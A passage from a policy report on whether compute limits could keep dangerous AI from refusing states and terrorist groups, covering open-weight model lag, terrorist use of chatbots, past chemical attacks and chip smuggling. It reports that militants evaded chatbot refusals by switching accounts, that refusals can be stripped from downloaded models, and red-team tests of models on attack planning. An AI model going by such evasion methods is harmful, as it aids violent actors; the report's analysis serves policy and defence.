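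The study leaves out failed experiments, the follow-up work of checking that an idea still helps at large scale, and innovations that companies keep secret. These omissions make research appear to need less computing than it does. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would use computing more sparingly, so a cap would allow more innovations than the count suggests. Excluding innovations that needed almost no computing, the computing used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued to 2028, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP and around a thousand H100s, and a cap would matter more.

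*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes a different approach and finds a stronger effect. It models the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In the model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of task length. This result follows from the assumption that AI can't speed up its own software research without more hardware, which the paper calls contestable. That assumption is weaker now than a year ago, because AI already does part of the research at leading companies. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress just by running, without a large training run that anyone could detect.

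Direct limits on computing probably wouldn't be enough, which is why the MIRI draft also restricts research. By the formula for delay, if those restrictions slowed the yearly fall in the computing needed from tenfold to twofold, a hundredfold gap would last 6.6 years instead of two. But the restrictions would also have to hold in countries that never joined, because researchers could move there.

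### Copying, adapting and running a model

Everything so far concerns training a new model. A refuser who can download one doesn't have to.

Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 graphics processors, such as the H100, and that running it takes a single cluster of only a few. Memory is usually the tightest constraint on a small set of chips, because the machine has to hold all the model's parameters. The best open-weight models take up around one terabyte. The largest unmonitored set of chips that the MIRI draft allows, sixteen H100s, has 1.28 terabytes of memory, which is just about enough to run these models in full. Compressed versions need less.

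Adapting a model to a new purpose also takes little computing. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of one). Further training of a model with 32 billion active parameters on 100 million tokens would therefore take about 2×10^19 FLOP, or in theory twenty minutes on sixteen H100s. The MIRI draft bans further training only above 10^23 FLOP, which the same chips would take 73 days to reach, so a small group would have a lot of room to specialise a model it could never have built.

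Running costs are also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year, with better algorithms accounting for a factor of about three. Cheaper chips and competition among sellers explain the rest.

### How far behind the downloadable models are

A small group that downloads its AI has to wait until a capability that first appeared in a closed model is available in an open-weight one. Several research groups have measured this delay, and their estimates depend on the test they used.

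In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by four months on average. For each day from January to late May, its analysts took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is generous to open models because it counts a statistical near-tie as catching up. When the analysts required the open model to score higher, the lag grew to six months. They note that the true gap may be larger because companies do not always release their best closed models.

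Public benchmarks overstate how well open models perform, because developers can tune their models to them. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares nine public benchmarks with eight whose questions are mostly secret. For each score level, usually every five percentage points, it measures how long after the first closed model an open model got there. The gap was four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones. Some of the difference may arise because the services that host open models for these tests occasionally run them badly. But eight to ten months is probably closer to what a user would notice, and the post suggests that the gap on real work may be even larger.

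Models small enough to run on a home computer lag only a little more. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models able to run on one top gaming card, an Nvidia RTX 5090 costing under $2,500, trailed the frontier by 6.3 to 12.4 months, depending on the benchmark. The longest lag was in a ranking based on users' preferences, and small models are especially likely to owe their scores to tuning. No proposed limit on computing comes close to restricting a single gaming card.

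Hacking ability is a useful check on these averages because government testers measure it directly. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 separate security tasks, from novice to expert level, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. In 2025 AISI had found gaps of six to ten months.

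The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached much the same result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks and the six-month-old GPT-5.2 overall. Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An October analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* still put GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind the best closed models.

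The evidence doesn't show a clear trend in the gap between open and closed models. AISI saw the gap in hacking ability narrow, while the LessWrong analysis found that the general gap had been widening since January 2025. AISI also cautions that its result can't be used to predict when open models will match the big jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. A lag of four to ten months is a reasonable estimate for most abilities, though it could be longer after a sudden advance.

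These lags come from a world without compute limits, and a binding agreement would change them. The leading open-weight models required large training runs. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-V3.2 at about 4.2×10^24 FLOP and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at about 5.8×10^24. The MIRI draft would ban both. If China joined and enforced the ban, few better free models would be released, and small groups would be left with whatever was already online. The best argument that compute limits can hold back terrorists is that they would stop companies from training models that terrorists could then download.

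### Harm that fits under any limit

For some kinds of harm, the models already online are enough. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at the US research organisation RAND, tried to estimate how much computing such harm takes. He chose real cases of disinformation, email fraud, voice cloning and faked images, including an automated campaign around the Brexit referendum. For each case, he listed the texts, images and recordings an attacker would have to generate, and measured the computing needed to produce them with models of under 30 billion parameters.

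Nearly all the campaigns would run on consumer-grade hardware. Ten of Nvidia's V100 data-centre chips from 2017 would be more than enough for even the highest estimates, and someone could buy them second-hand for a few thousand dollars. They equal about 1.3 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of the MIRI draft's allowance.

Governments could not easily fix this by lowering the limit. Puri ran the same measurements on ordinary uses of AI, such as predicting protein structures, transcribing calls and filtering spam. Each needed more computing than any of the harmful campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop any of those campaigns would also block all of these ordinary uses.

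The study measures how much computing these campaigns need, not whether they would succeed. Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that models this small can carry out all of them well, although he expects the models to become good enough soon. The cases are frauds and propaganda, which do real damage but far less than mass killing. They show that compute limits are the wrong tool for harms of this kind, but leave open whether the limits could help with worse ones.

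### What a lead is good for

Supporters of compute limits can accept all of this and still think the limits worthwhile. Those with the most computing get each new capability first and can run many more copies of the models that have it. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose building the means of enforcement into AI chips. They expect that malicious actors would still get small amounts of unregistered computing, but think the system could govern the most powerful models, which they consider the most likely source of serious international danger. On this view, the months before a capability spreads give time to prepare, and the stronger models held by those with the most computing can help.

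Whether a rich developer keeps its lead over a poor one depends on the kind of ability being measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a rich developer, whose spending on computing grows exponentially, with a poor one, whose spending stays flat. Better chips and algorithms increase the effective computing of both, but the rich developer's grows faster. If performance has a ceiling, as a score out of 100 does, both developers approach it and the gap between them shrinks toward zero. If performance has no ceiling, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is itself extremely slow. The length of task that an AI can complete has no obvious ceiling, so the rich developer stays ahead indefinitely on that measure.

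The usefulness of the same AI ability may or may not have a ceiling, depending on the goal. If a terrorist group needs one workable answer to a fixed question, it doesn't matter how much better the government's model is once a free model can give that answer. But an attacker trying to get into an actively defended network faces an opponent who also improves, so a lead can keep its value.

A lead therefore helps most against cyberattack. A defender with the better model can find and repair flaws in important software before the same ability is free to download, and AISI describes the gap as preparation time. But the repairs have to reach users. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users, so finding the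 flaws first did not yet protect anyone. A six-month lead is much more useful to an organisation that updates its software in a week than to a hospital that takes a year.

A lead helps less against biological and chemical attacks. Better AI might speed up the design of vaccines or detectors, but governments must still test, manufacture and deploy them, which usually takes longer than four to ten months. If an open model ever gives a novice the missing knowledge, the remaining obstacles are materials, skill and the police. Fraud falls in between because banks and email providers can filter a lot of it automatically.

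MIRI worries most about a superintelligence that nobody can control. Being ahead does not protect against this danger, because the leader may be the one to build it. Delay itself is valuable if researchers use the time to learn how to make such systems safe.

The argument from a lead also works better for some limits than for others. Under Belfield's milder scheme, supervised developers could keep training larger models and stay ahead of the refusers. Under the MIRI draft, they would have to stop. They would keep their existing models and have far more chips to run them on, but the refusers would be catching up with models that were no longer improving. If today's best models took 10^26 FLOP and a refusing state could manage 10^24, the parties' models would stay better for about two years if the computing needed fell tenfold a year, or about four years if it fell threefold. After that, the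 parties' remaining advantage would be that they could run more copies.

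## Terrorist groups: their use of AI so far, and the record with chemical weapons

Terrorists use AI mostly as other customers do, by opening accounts with commercial chatbots and asking questions. The evidence comes from court files, interviews, UN monitoring and AI companies. It is strongest for propaganda, and it includes no confirmed case of a terrorist group using AI to make a chemical or biological weapon.

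### Propaganda and translation

In their report on the second half of 2025, the UN experts who monitor sanctions on al-Qaeda and the Islamic State say that terrorist groups had become more proficient with AI, mainly in propaganda (UN Security Council, *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council*, 2026). AI translation helped the groups reach audiences in several languages quickly, and sympathisers then spread the messages. In Somalia, al-Shabaab was also starting to use AI, along with encrypted messaging and satellite phones, to avoid interception. The experts did not consider any of this a step change in capability.

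UN News (2026) reported in February that the UN's counter-terrorism office was also seeing growing use of AI by terrorists, particularly to radicalise and recruit people. In August, UN officials told the Security Council that the Islamic State's use of technology, including AI and drones, was becoming more sophisticated (United Nations, *Strong International Cooperation, Concrete Action Key to Defeat Da’esh’s Expansive, Adaptive Network*, 2026).

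This work takes very little computing. The German broadcaster DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) describes extremists on the messaging app Telegram who exchanged prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. They could also do without a subscription, because a good laptop can run an open model with 7 billion parameters. Puri cites an experiment in which open models as small as this were more politically persuasive than a human control group.

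### Planning attacks

In an early court case, a chatbot had given an attacker encouragement more than information. Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in December 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Prosecutors showed that he had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot that encouraged him. American investigators have since said that two bombers had asked chatbots about explosives. One attacked in Las Vegas in January 2025 and the other at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May, and in each case only the bomber died.

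Such cases are becoming more common. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, has identified at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 (*“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, 2026). The AI sometimes had little to do with the violence. A 16-year-old who stabbed classmates in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 had used ChatGPT to help write his manifesto.

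The deadliest attack with a reported link to a chatbot is the explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025, which killed 15 people. Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand, according to *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026). The experts reporting to the UN Security Council relay a claim that connects the attack to a different group, Jaish-i-Mohammed, so the identity of the attackers is in some doubt.

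The most detailed evidence comes from north-eastern Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two main factions, one of which is Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP). According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they told her that both factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to identify captured equipment, troubleshoot weapons, improve explosives, plan attacks and review them afterwards. One former fighter said that commanders had learned from AI to send 20 men on some missions where they would previously have sent 200.

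The factions also "institutionalized" this use through specialised units and internal training, according to Juelich, quoted by ADF Magazine. Foreign operatives, some linked to the Islamic State, visited camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders, and one session involved 30 to 50 people. Specialist units managed the accounts and paid subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they passed questions up the chain of command. When a chatbot refused a request, trained users looked for ways round the refusal, asked their outside trainers or switched accounts.

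Juelich's interviewees are former fighters, who may exaggerate or misremember. She did not measure how much AI improved the factions' abilities, and she does not claim that it made any otherwise impossible attack possible. Still, her account differs from that of the UN experts, who saw mainly propaganda. This is probably partly because the UN team relies on what governments tell it, and outsiders can see a group's propaganda more easily than the rest of its work. Juelich's interviews are better evidence of what happened inside the camps, but they do not refute the UN team's judgement that there was no step change in capability.

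Experts also disagree about how much chatbots help terrorists. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that bomb-making information is fairly easy to find elsewhere and that AI is unlikely to make attacks more successful, because success depends on many other things. Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, agreed that determined people will find most information. He worries more that chatbots are fast and, unlike manuals, can coach someone through problems in conversation. The Nigerian accounts of repeated troubleshooting give some support to his concern.

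### Drones, hacking and the worst weapons

Drones are spreading quickly among these groups, but how much AI has contributed is unclear. ISWAP carried out seven drone attacks between January and October 2025, compared with one in 2024, and bought parts through ordinary commercial channels. The UN team does not attribute the increase to AI. Researchers who study Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), al-Qaeda's affiliate in Mali, believe it used AI to help modify its drones. All these accounts describe drones that find and attack targets on their own as a fear for the future.

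Most documented hacking with AI is by criminals and governments, and AI companies' threat reports deal mainly with them. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Three months later it described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. A terrorist group could subscribe to Claude and try the same thing, but there is no publicly confirmed case. In 2025 the UN team found al-Qaeda and the Islamic State still appealing for computer experts to join them, which suggests that chatbots had not replaced such experts.

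There are no documented chemical or biological attacks in which terrorists used AI, only statements of interest and tests of models. Some of Juelich's interviewees were open to weapons that would cause mass casualties, although their factions had used AI only for conventional weapons. Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 AI models more than 2,300 requests modelled on real cases and judged 32% of the answers usable. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms.

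A later round of the same group's tests covered more than 130 models, and three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. In November the US Congress's auditors released *Artificial Intelligence: Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), whose title gives the main result. Tests like these measure what a chatbot will tell someone, not whether that person could then carry out the plan. The record with chemical weapons is more informative about that.

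### Where the computing was

Where investigators or witnesses named the tools, the attackers used hosted chatbots, which run on the AI companies' own computers. Boko Haram's AI units needed laptops, internet connections and somebody to pay the bills. A limit of sixteen H100s per unmonitored cluster would not have affected these units, and the MIRI draft would have allowed the companies' data centres to operate as declared facilities. The draft's limit on training would have prevented the development of GPT-4, but only if the limit had been in force by 2022.

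Some of these groups could afford a cluster of AI chips. JNIM reportedly received about $50 million in 2025 for a single kidnapping, enough to buy about 1,600 H100s at that year's prices. Nothing in the UN team's account suggests that JNIM wanted any. A subscription costs almost nothing and gives access to a better model than JNIM could train.

### Aum Shinrikyo

A group with that much money once tried to make a weapon of mass destruction. Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga school that Shoko Asahara opened in Tokyo in 1984. By 1995 it had about 10,000 followers in Japan and probably more in Russia. Estimates of its wealth range from several hundred million dollars to more than $1 billion. It recruited science graduates, and its chief chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree in organic chemistry.

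Aum bought chemicals and equipment inside Japan through front companies, some of which traded as chemical dealers, so export controls were little help. The sect built a plant near Mount Fuji to produce about 70 tonnes of sarin, a nerve agent. Its chemical programme reportedly cost around $30 million. The plant never worked as intended. Leaks injured workers and neighbours complained of fumes, so the sect relied on small batches from its laboratories.

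On 27 June 1994, members of the sect released sarin from a converted truck in the city of Matsumoto. Their targets were judges hearing a land dispute against the sect. The judges survived, but eight other people died and hundreds were injured. One of the eight died after fourteen years of severe brain damage. The police at first suspected her husband, a local man who had reported the emergency.

By November the police had found traces of sarin in soil near Aum's compound. A national newspaper reported the discovery on New Year's Day 1995, and Aum hurriedly destroyed most of its stock and disguised the plant. It then learned that the police were planning a large raid for 22 March. On 20 March, five members punctured bags of hastily made, impure sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. Thirteen people died, and a fourteenth died of her injuries in 2020. More than 5,000 went to hospital, many of them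 frightened but not poisoned.

The toll was terrible but far below what Aum had planned. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and several colleagues later interviewed imprisoned members and concluded that chemical weapons were probably easier for such a group to acquire than biological ones. Aum's attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin killed nobody. But the sect also had great difficulty producing and spreading sarin, despite its money, trained chemists and several years of work.

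Police pressure also helped, but it came late because Aum's status as a recognised religious corporation made the authorities cautious, and separate prefectural forces did not combine what they knew. When the sect came to expect a raid, it got rid of most of its sarin.

The Chemical Weapons Convention did not take effect until two years after Aum's Tokyo attack, so the attack is no evidence about how well the convention works, though it is sometimes treated as a failure of the convention. Japan had signed the convention but had not yet passed the domestic laws it requires, and parliament outlawed making sarin only in April 1995, a month after the attack. With such a law in place, the soil samples would probably have given the police grounds to act four months before the attack, so the case is an argument for domestic criminal law.

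### The Islamic State's chemical attacks

The Islamic State made its chemical weapons while the convention was in force and both Iraq and Syria were parties to it. It could do so because neither government controlled the territory where the group made them. After the group captured Mosul in June 2014, it had university laboratories, stocks of industrial chemicals and a population that included trained scientists.

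The Islamic State mainly used chlorine and sulfur mustard. Chlorine is an industrial chemical that towns need to purify water, so no government can simply ban it. The group's predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, had already put it in truck bombs in 2006 and 2007. Sulfur mustard, which blisters the skin and lungs, has hardly any peaceful use, and the Chemical Weapons Convention controls it strictly. The analyst Columb Strack called the Islamic State the first non-state group to make a banned chemical warfare agent and fire it in projectiles. His firm, IHS Markit, counted 71 alleged chemical attacks by the group in the three years to mid-2017. The attacks injured many people but killed far fewer than the group's guns and bombs did.

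International investigators needed years to say officially who was responsible. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, could initially confirm chemical use but had no mandate to name the culprit. In August 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN–OPCW mechanism for that purpose. It blamed the Islamic State for mustard attacks at Marea in August 2015 and Umm Hawsh in September 2016, both in northern Syria. It also blamed the Syrian government for other attacks, and Russia vetoed the mechanism's renewal in November 2017.

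OPCW members then voted to give the organisation its own attribution team. In February 2024 this team found the Islamic State responsible for another mustard attack on Marea, on 1 September 2015. Its investigators interviewed witnesses, examined samples and remains of munitions, worked out that the shells came from territory the group held, and asked who else had the agent and the means to fire it. In Iraq, a separate UN team investigated the March 2016 mustard attack on the town of Taza Khurmatu and drew on the Islamic State's own documents.

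None of this stopped the attacks while they were happening, but military force did much more. American forces captured a leading figure in the chemical programme in February 2016 and bombed a suspected production site near Mosul that September. Reported attacks became rare as Iraqi forces closed in on Mosul. The group lost its laboratories when Iraqi forces retook the city in July 2017.

### Which restraints carry over to AI

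The obstacles that held back Aum and the Islamic State have rough counterparts in AI. Some of these counterparts depend on a company running the model, so they no longer apply when users can download it.

| Restraint on chemical weapons | Counterpart in AI | After a model is downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Control of precursor chemicals | Checks on orders of chemicals and synthetic DNA | Still works |
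| Checks on buyers | Identity checks on chatbot and cloud accounts | Works only for rented computing |
| Police investigation | Chat records and reports from AI companies | Records disappear, but purchases and informants remain |
| Lack of skill | Refusals by the model | Users can remove refusals |
| Loss of territory | Loss of laboratories and data centres | The model survives as a copied file |

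Controls on materials are the most durable, because even a better plan needs ingredients. Since 2021, sellers in the European Union have had to report suspicious purchases of explosives ingredients within 24 hours. Such rules are most effective against a lone attacker. Aum set up its own dealers and the Islamic State captured a city's supplies, so neither had to buy from a shop that might become suspicious.

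Biology has the same kind of check. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each request with the sequences of dangerous organisms and verify who is asking. AI can weaken this check. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that screening software missed many AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Governments can keep improving this screening no matter how many models are already online, but they cannot do the same with a limit on training.

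Safeguards in hosted models are useful but uneven. A company can refuse a request, close an account and keep the conversation as evidence. But Boko Haram's trained users treated refusals and closed accounts as a nuisance, and evidence only helps if someone passes it on. British Columbia has said it will sue OpenAI for failing to report violent ChatGPT activity by an 18-year-old who carried out a mass school shooting in February 2026. Similarly, the Japanese police had important clues about Aum months before its subway attack but did not prevent it.

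Stricter hosts may also drive some users away. Puri notes that OpenAI made small offline models more attractive to attackers by closing accounts used for cyberattacks. These models require no account and no company monitors their use, but they lag a few months behind the best closed models.

A model's lack of dangerous knowledge, though, can still limit misuse after it has been downloaded. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes its developers' tests of an open model for dangerous military and dual-use knowledge. They tested both the normal versions and "abliterated" ones, from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. Neither gave useful information in the cases they analysed. These were the developers' own tests of a single model family, and a stronger open model might well know more. But the result suggests that developers who worry about release should pay attention to what a model has learned,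 since users can remove its tendency to refuse.

Of the restraints on terrorist groups, AI could most directly weaken lack of skill. Aum's chemists had textbooks and degrees but struggled with equipment, accidents and scaling up production. Advice from AI might have helped with some of these problems, though it could not have built the plant or kept the neighbours from noticing. This is a reason to expect AI to help organised groups with money and workshops more than isolated amateurs, and those groups are also the best able to get round checks on buyers.

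### The Brookings–Tsinghua exchange

Controls on users and materials work better if the main AI powers apply them together. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI and security since 2019. Four participants published a set of essays on this problem, and none of the four proposes limiting compute.

Chan opens the exchange in *AI risks from non-state actors* with three proposals. Under the first, the United States and China would agree on common safety guidelines for AI models, including limits on what models may output about cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Otherwise, malicious users would choose the most permissive system in either country, which he calls "safety arbitrage". The Nigerian interviews support this concern, since the factions used DeepSeek alongside several American models.

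Chan's second proposal is for the two governments to share information about people who try to misuse AI, including examples of their prompts and methods. This could help against a group that moves to another company whenever one closes its account. He acknowledges that past cooperation on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs was limited. His third proposal is to set up emergency hotlines. If a group attacked one country and made the attack appear to come from the other, officials could talk before anyone retaliated.

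Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings supports these ideas but doubts that they will be enough. Biological laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive sites that help inspectors count nuclear facilities, and governments have never agreed on a way to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. He would add screening of people who want access to advanced DNA synthesis, and what he calls "societal verification" of top scientists' work. He expects such measures to succeed only if the major powers stop using advanced technologies against one another, and he ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a settlement both can accept. Controlling terrorists would then depend on resolving one of the hardest disputes in world politics, while Chan's proposals could start much sooner.

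Qi Haotian, writing from the Chinese side, thinks cooperation is achievable under three conditions. It should focus on specific dangers, such as attacks on hospitals or help with designing pathogens, and leave ideology aside. It should proceed in small steps, starting with parallel safety practices and limited technical exchanges, so that each success builds some trust. And it should not obstruct economic development, especially in poorer countries. The last condition conflicts with strict compute limits, because Qi warns against broad restrictions on the spread of AI capabilities, but it is compatible with screening DNA orders or blocking help with weapons.

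Zheng Lefeng goes further, arguing that two countries cannot do this alone. He says the nuclear regime kept weapons from terrorists through controls on materials, duties on governments to police their own residents, and a shared view among the major powers that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. He thinks AI is too cheap and widespread for quantitative limits or material controls to work in the same way, and he prefers shared red lines that the two countries would take to the United Nations. His argument is persuasive for AI models but less so for the weapons people fear terrorists will make with them, because those still require materials that somebody has to sell.

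Chan's guidelines also leave a gap, because they concern how companies deploy models, and a company that publishes its model's parameters no longer controls the deployment. To close that gap, the two governments would have to agree on tests that a model must pass before its developer releases it for download. China's interest would be especially important because its companies produce most of the best open-weight models.

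## Keeping chips out of a refusing state

A government that wants to train a large model needs thousands of AI chips, which it has to make, buy or smuggle in. Hardly any government could make them.

### Who makes an AI chip

Making an AI chip takes several companies, and a few firms dominate each step. Engineers design the circuits, and a factory prints them onto silicon wafers. For the finest patterns, the factory uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength. A packaging plant then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which deliver data fast enough to keep the processor working.

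| Step | Main suppliers | China's own position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD and Google (United States) | Huawei and others design usable AI chips |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC makes processors several years behind TSMC's, without EUV |
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker | No machine known to be in production use |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT is starting production; probably the main shortage |
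| Packaging | TSMC | Chinese firms are capable, and the gap is smaller |

TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, according to Scher and colleagues, and probably only two or three plants run the process used for most AI chips. AI chips are also easy to tell from phone chips made on similar production lines. Scher and colleagues therefore think inspectors could monitor production fairly easily.

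A country that can't carry out every step of chipmaking can't make a competitive chip. A coalition of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which supplies much of the equipment and chemicals, could cut off nearly any country. North Korea and Iran have no advanced chip industry, and Russia's best plants are many generations behind. Chips they already had would keep working for some years, but everyone else's stock would grow quickly. Epoch AI calculates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a stock equal to 1% of a quarter's sales today would equal about 0.06% of a quarter's sales in three years.

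China is the exception, though it is further behind than one would guess from its best models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that share could fall to around 1% by 2028. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

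Four percent of Nvidia's output is a lot for a small state, though little for a country that wants to match the United States. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Each is about a third as fast as an H100, so 30,000 of them, or 15% of that year's output, would match 10,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 operations in four months. If China stayed outside an agreement, it could supply an ally with that many chips. For now, its own developers are short of chips, which is some protection, but the shortage may ease as CXMT makes more memory.

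Even a coalition that controls every step of chip production can make mistakes. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found silicon made by TSMC, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei.

### Four years of American controls

The American restrictions on China are the only large test so far of keeping chips out of a country. China is a harder target than most refusing states would be, because it is rich and most of the world's electronics trade passes through or near it.

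The first rules, in October 2022, set performance thresholds, and Nvidia designed chips to avoid them. Its A800 and H800 were basically the restricted A100 and H100 with slower connections between chips, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). The Commerce Department tightened the rules a year later, and Nvidia produced another compliant chip, the H20. Chinese companies had bought almost $18 billion of H20s when Washington began requiring a licence for them in April 2025. Washington relented in July, and then China restricted imports.

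In December 2025 the Trump administration approved sales of the stronger H200 chip to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, blame such reversals on Washington's failure to define the harm it wants to prevent. They argue that without a definition, officials can renegotiate a computing threshold whenever commercial priorities change. A treaty would make such changes harder, but companies in member states would still want to sell.

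Congress is now trying to take some of the decision away from the administration. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for 18 months. It would also push allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. The House has not yet voted. When the measures were first added to the bill in July, China called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

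### How many chips got through

The most thorough estimate of smuggling, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at about 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is roughly a third of China's total AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI estimated the flow of smuggled chips into China in two ways. On the export side, its researchers added up every publicly alleged diversion in 2024 and 2025, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted that total for doubtful allegations, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of diverted chips, which gave about 530,000. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the roughly 200 to 12,000 chips each might sell in a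 year. Allowing for buyers who arrange their own imports, this gave about 700,000. The published figure combines the two estimates.

The detection rate causes much of the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that it is between 10% and 80%, and its central estimate relies on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

Two older estimates are lower but overlap with this one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and possibly as few as 10,000 or as many as several hundred thousand. CNAS (2025) describes this as an extrapolation from known cases. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The overlap is less reassuring than it would be if the estimates were independent, because ChinaTalk's analyst started from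 the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for the Chinese market.

Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs records often disagree for innocent reasons, but Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

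The controls still seem to have slowed China down. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Since 2022, about 10% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China, including from chips it made itself, and 72% in the United States. Some of that difference would exist without controls, because American companies have spent far more on data centres.

### The prosecutions

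American prosecutors describe much the same route in case after case. A front company orders servers for Southeast Asia, false papers name a legitimate user, and the servers go on to China. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals living near Los Angeles with sending Nvidia chips through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia for almost three years. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business, in a case involving more than $300 million of servers. Both cases appear in *5G CATS* (2026), a technical proposal for tracking chips.

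The largest case involves servers made by the American company Super Micro Computer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and others in connection with $2.5 billion of servers sold to a front company. The indictment alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and implies that much more did.

On 8 December prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to the case. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that some of the servers were for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and its customers. Megaspeed had already attracted attention because it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. One of Shao's own companies develops components for Chinese missiles and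 radar, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Most of these allegations have yet to be tested in court, and Liaw is awaiting trial.

In the alleged scheme, smugglers got past American inspections by showing inspectors replica servers after the real ones had left for China. This improved on an older method. Gregory Allen, a Washington policy analyst, told a House committee in 2025 that smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and put them on other machines before an inspection.

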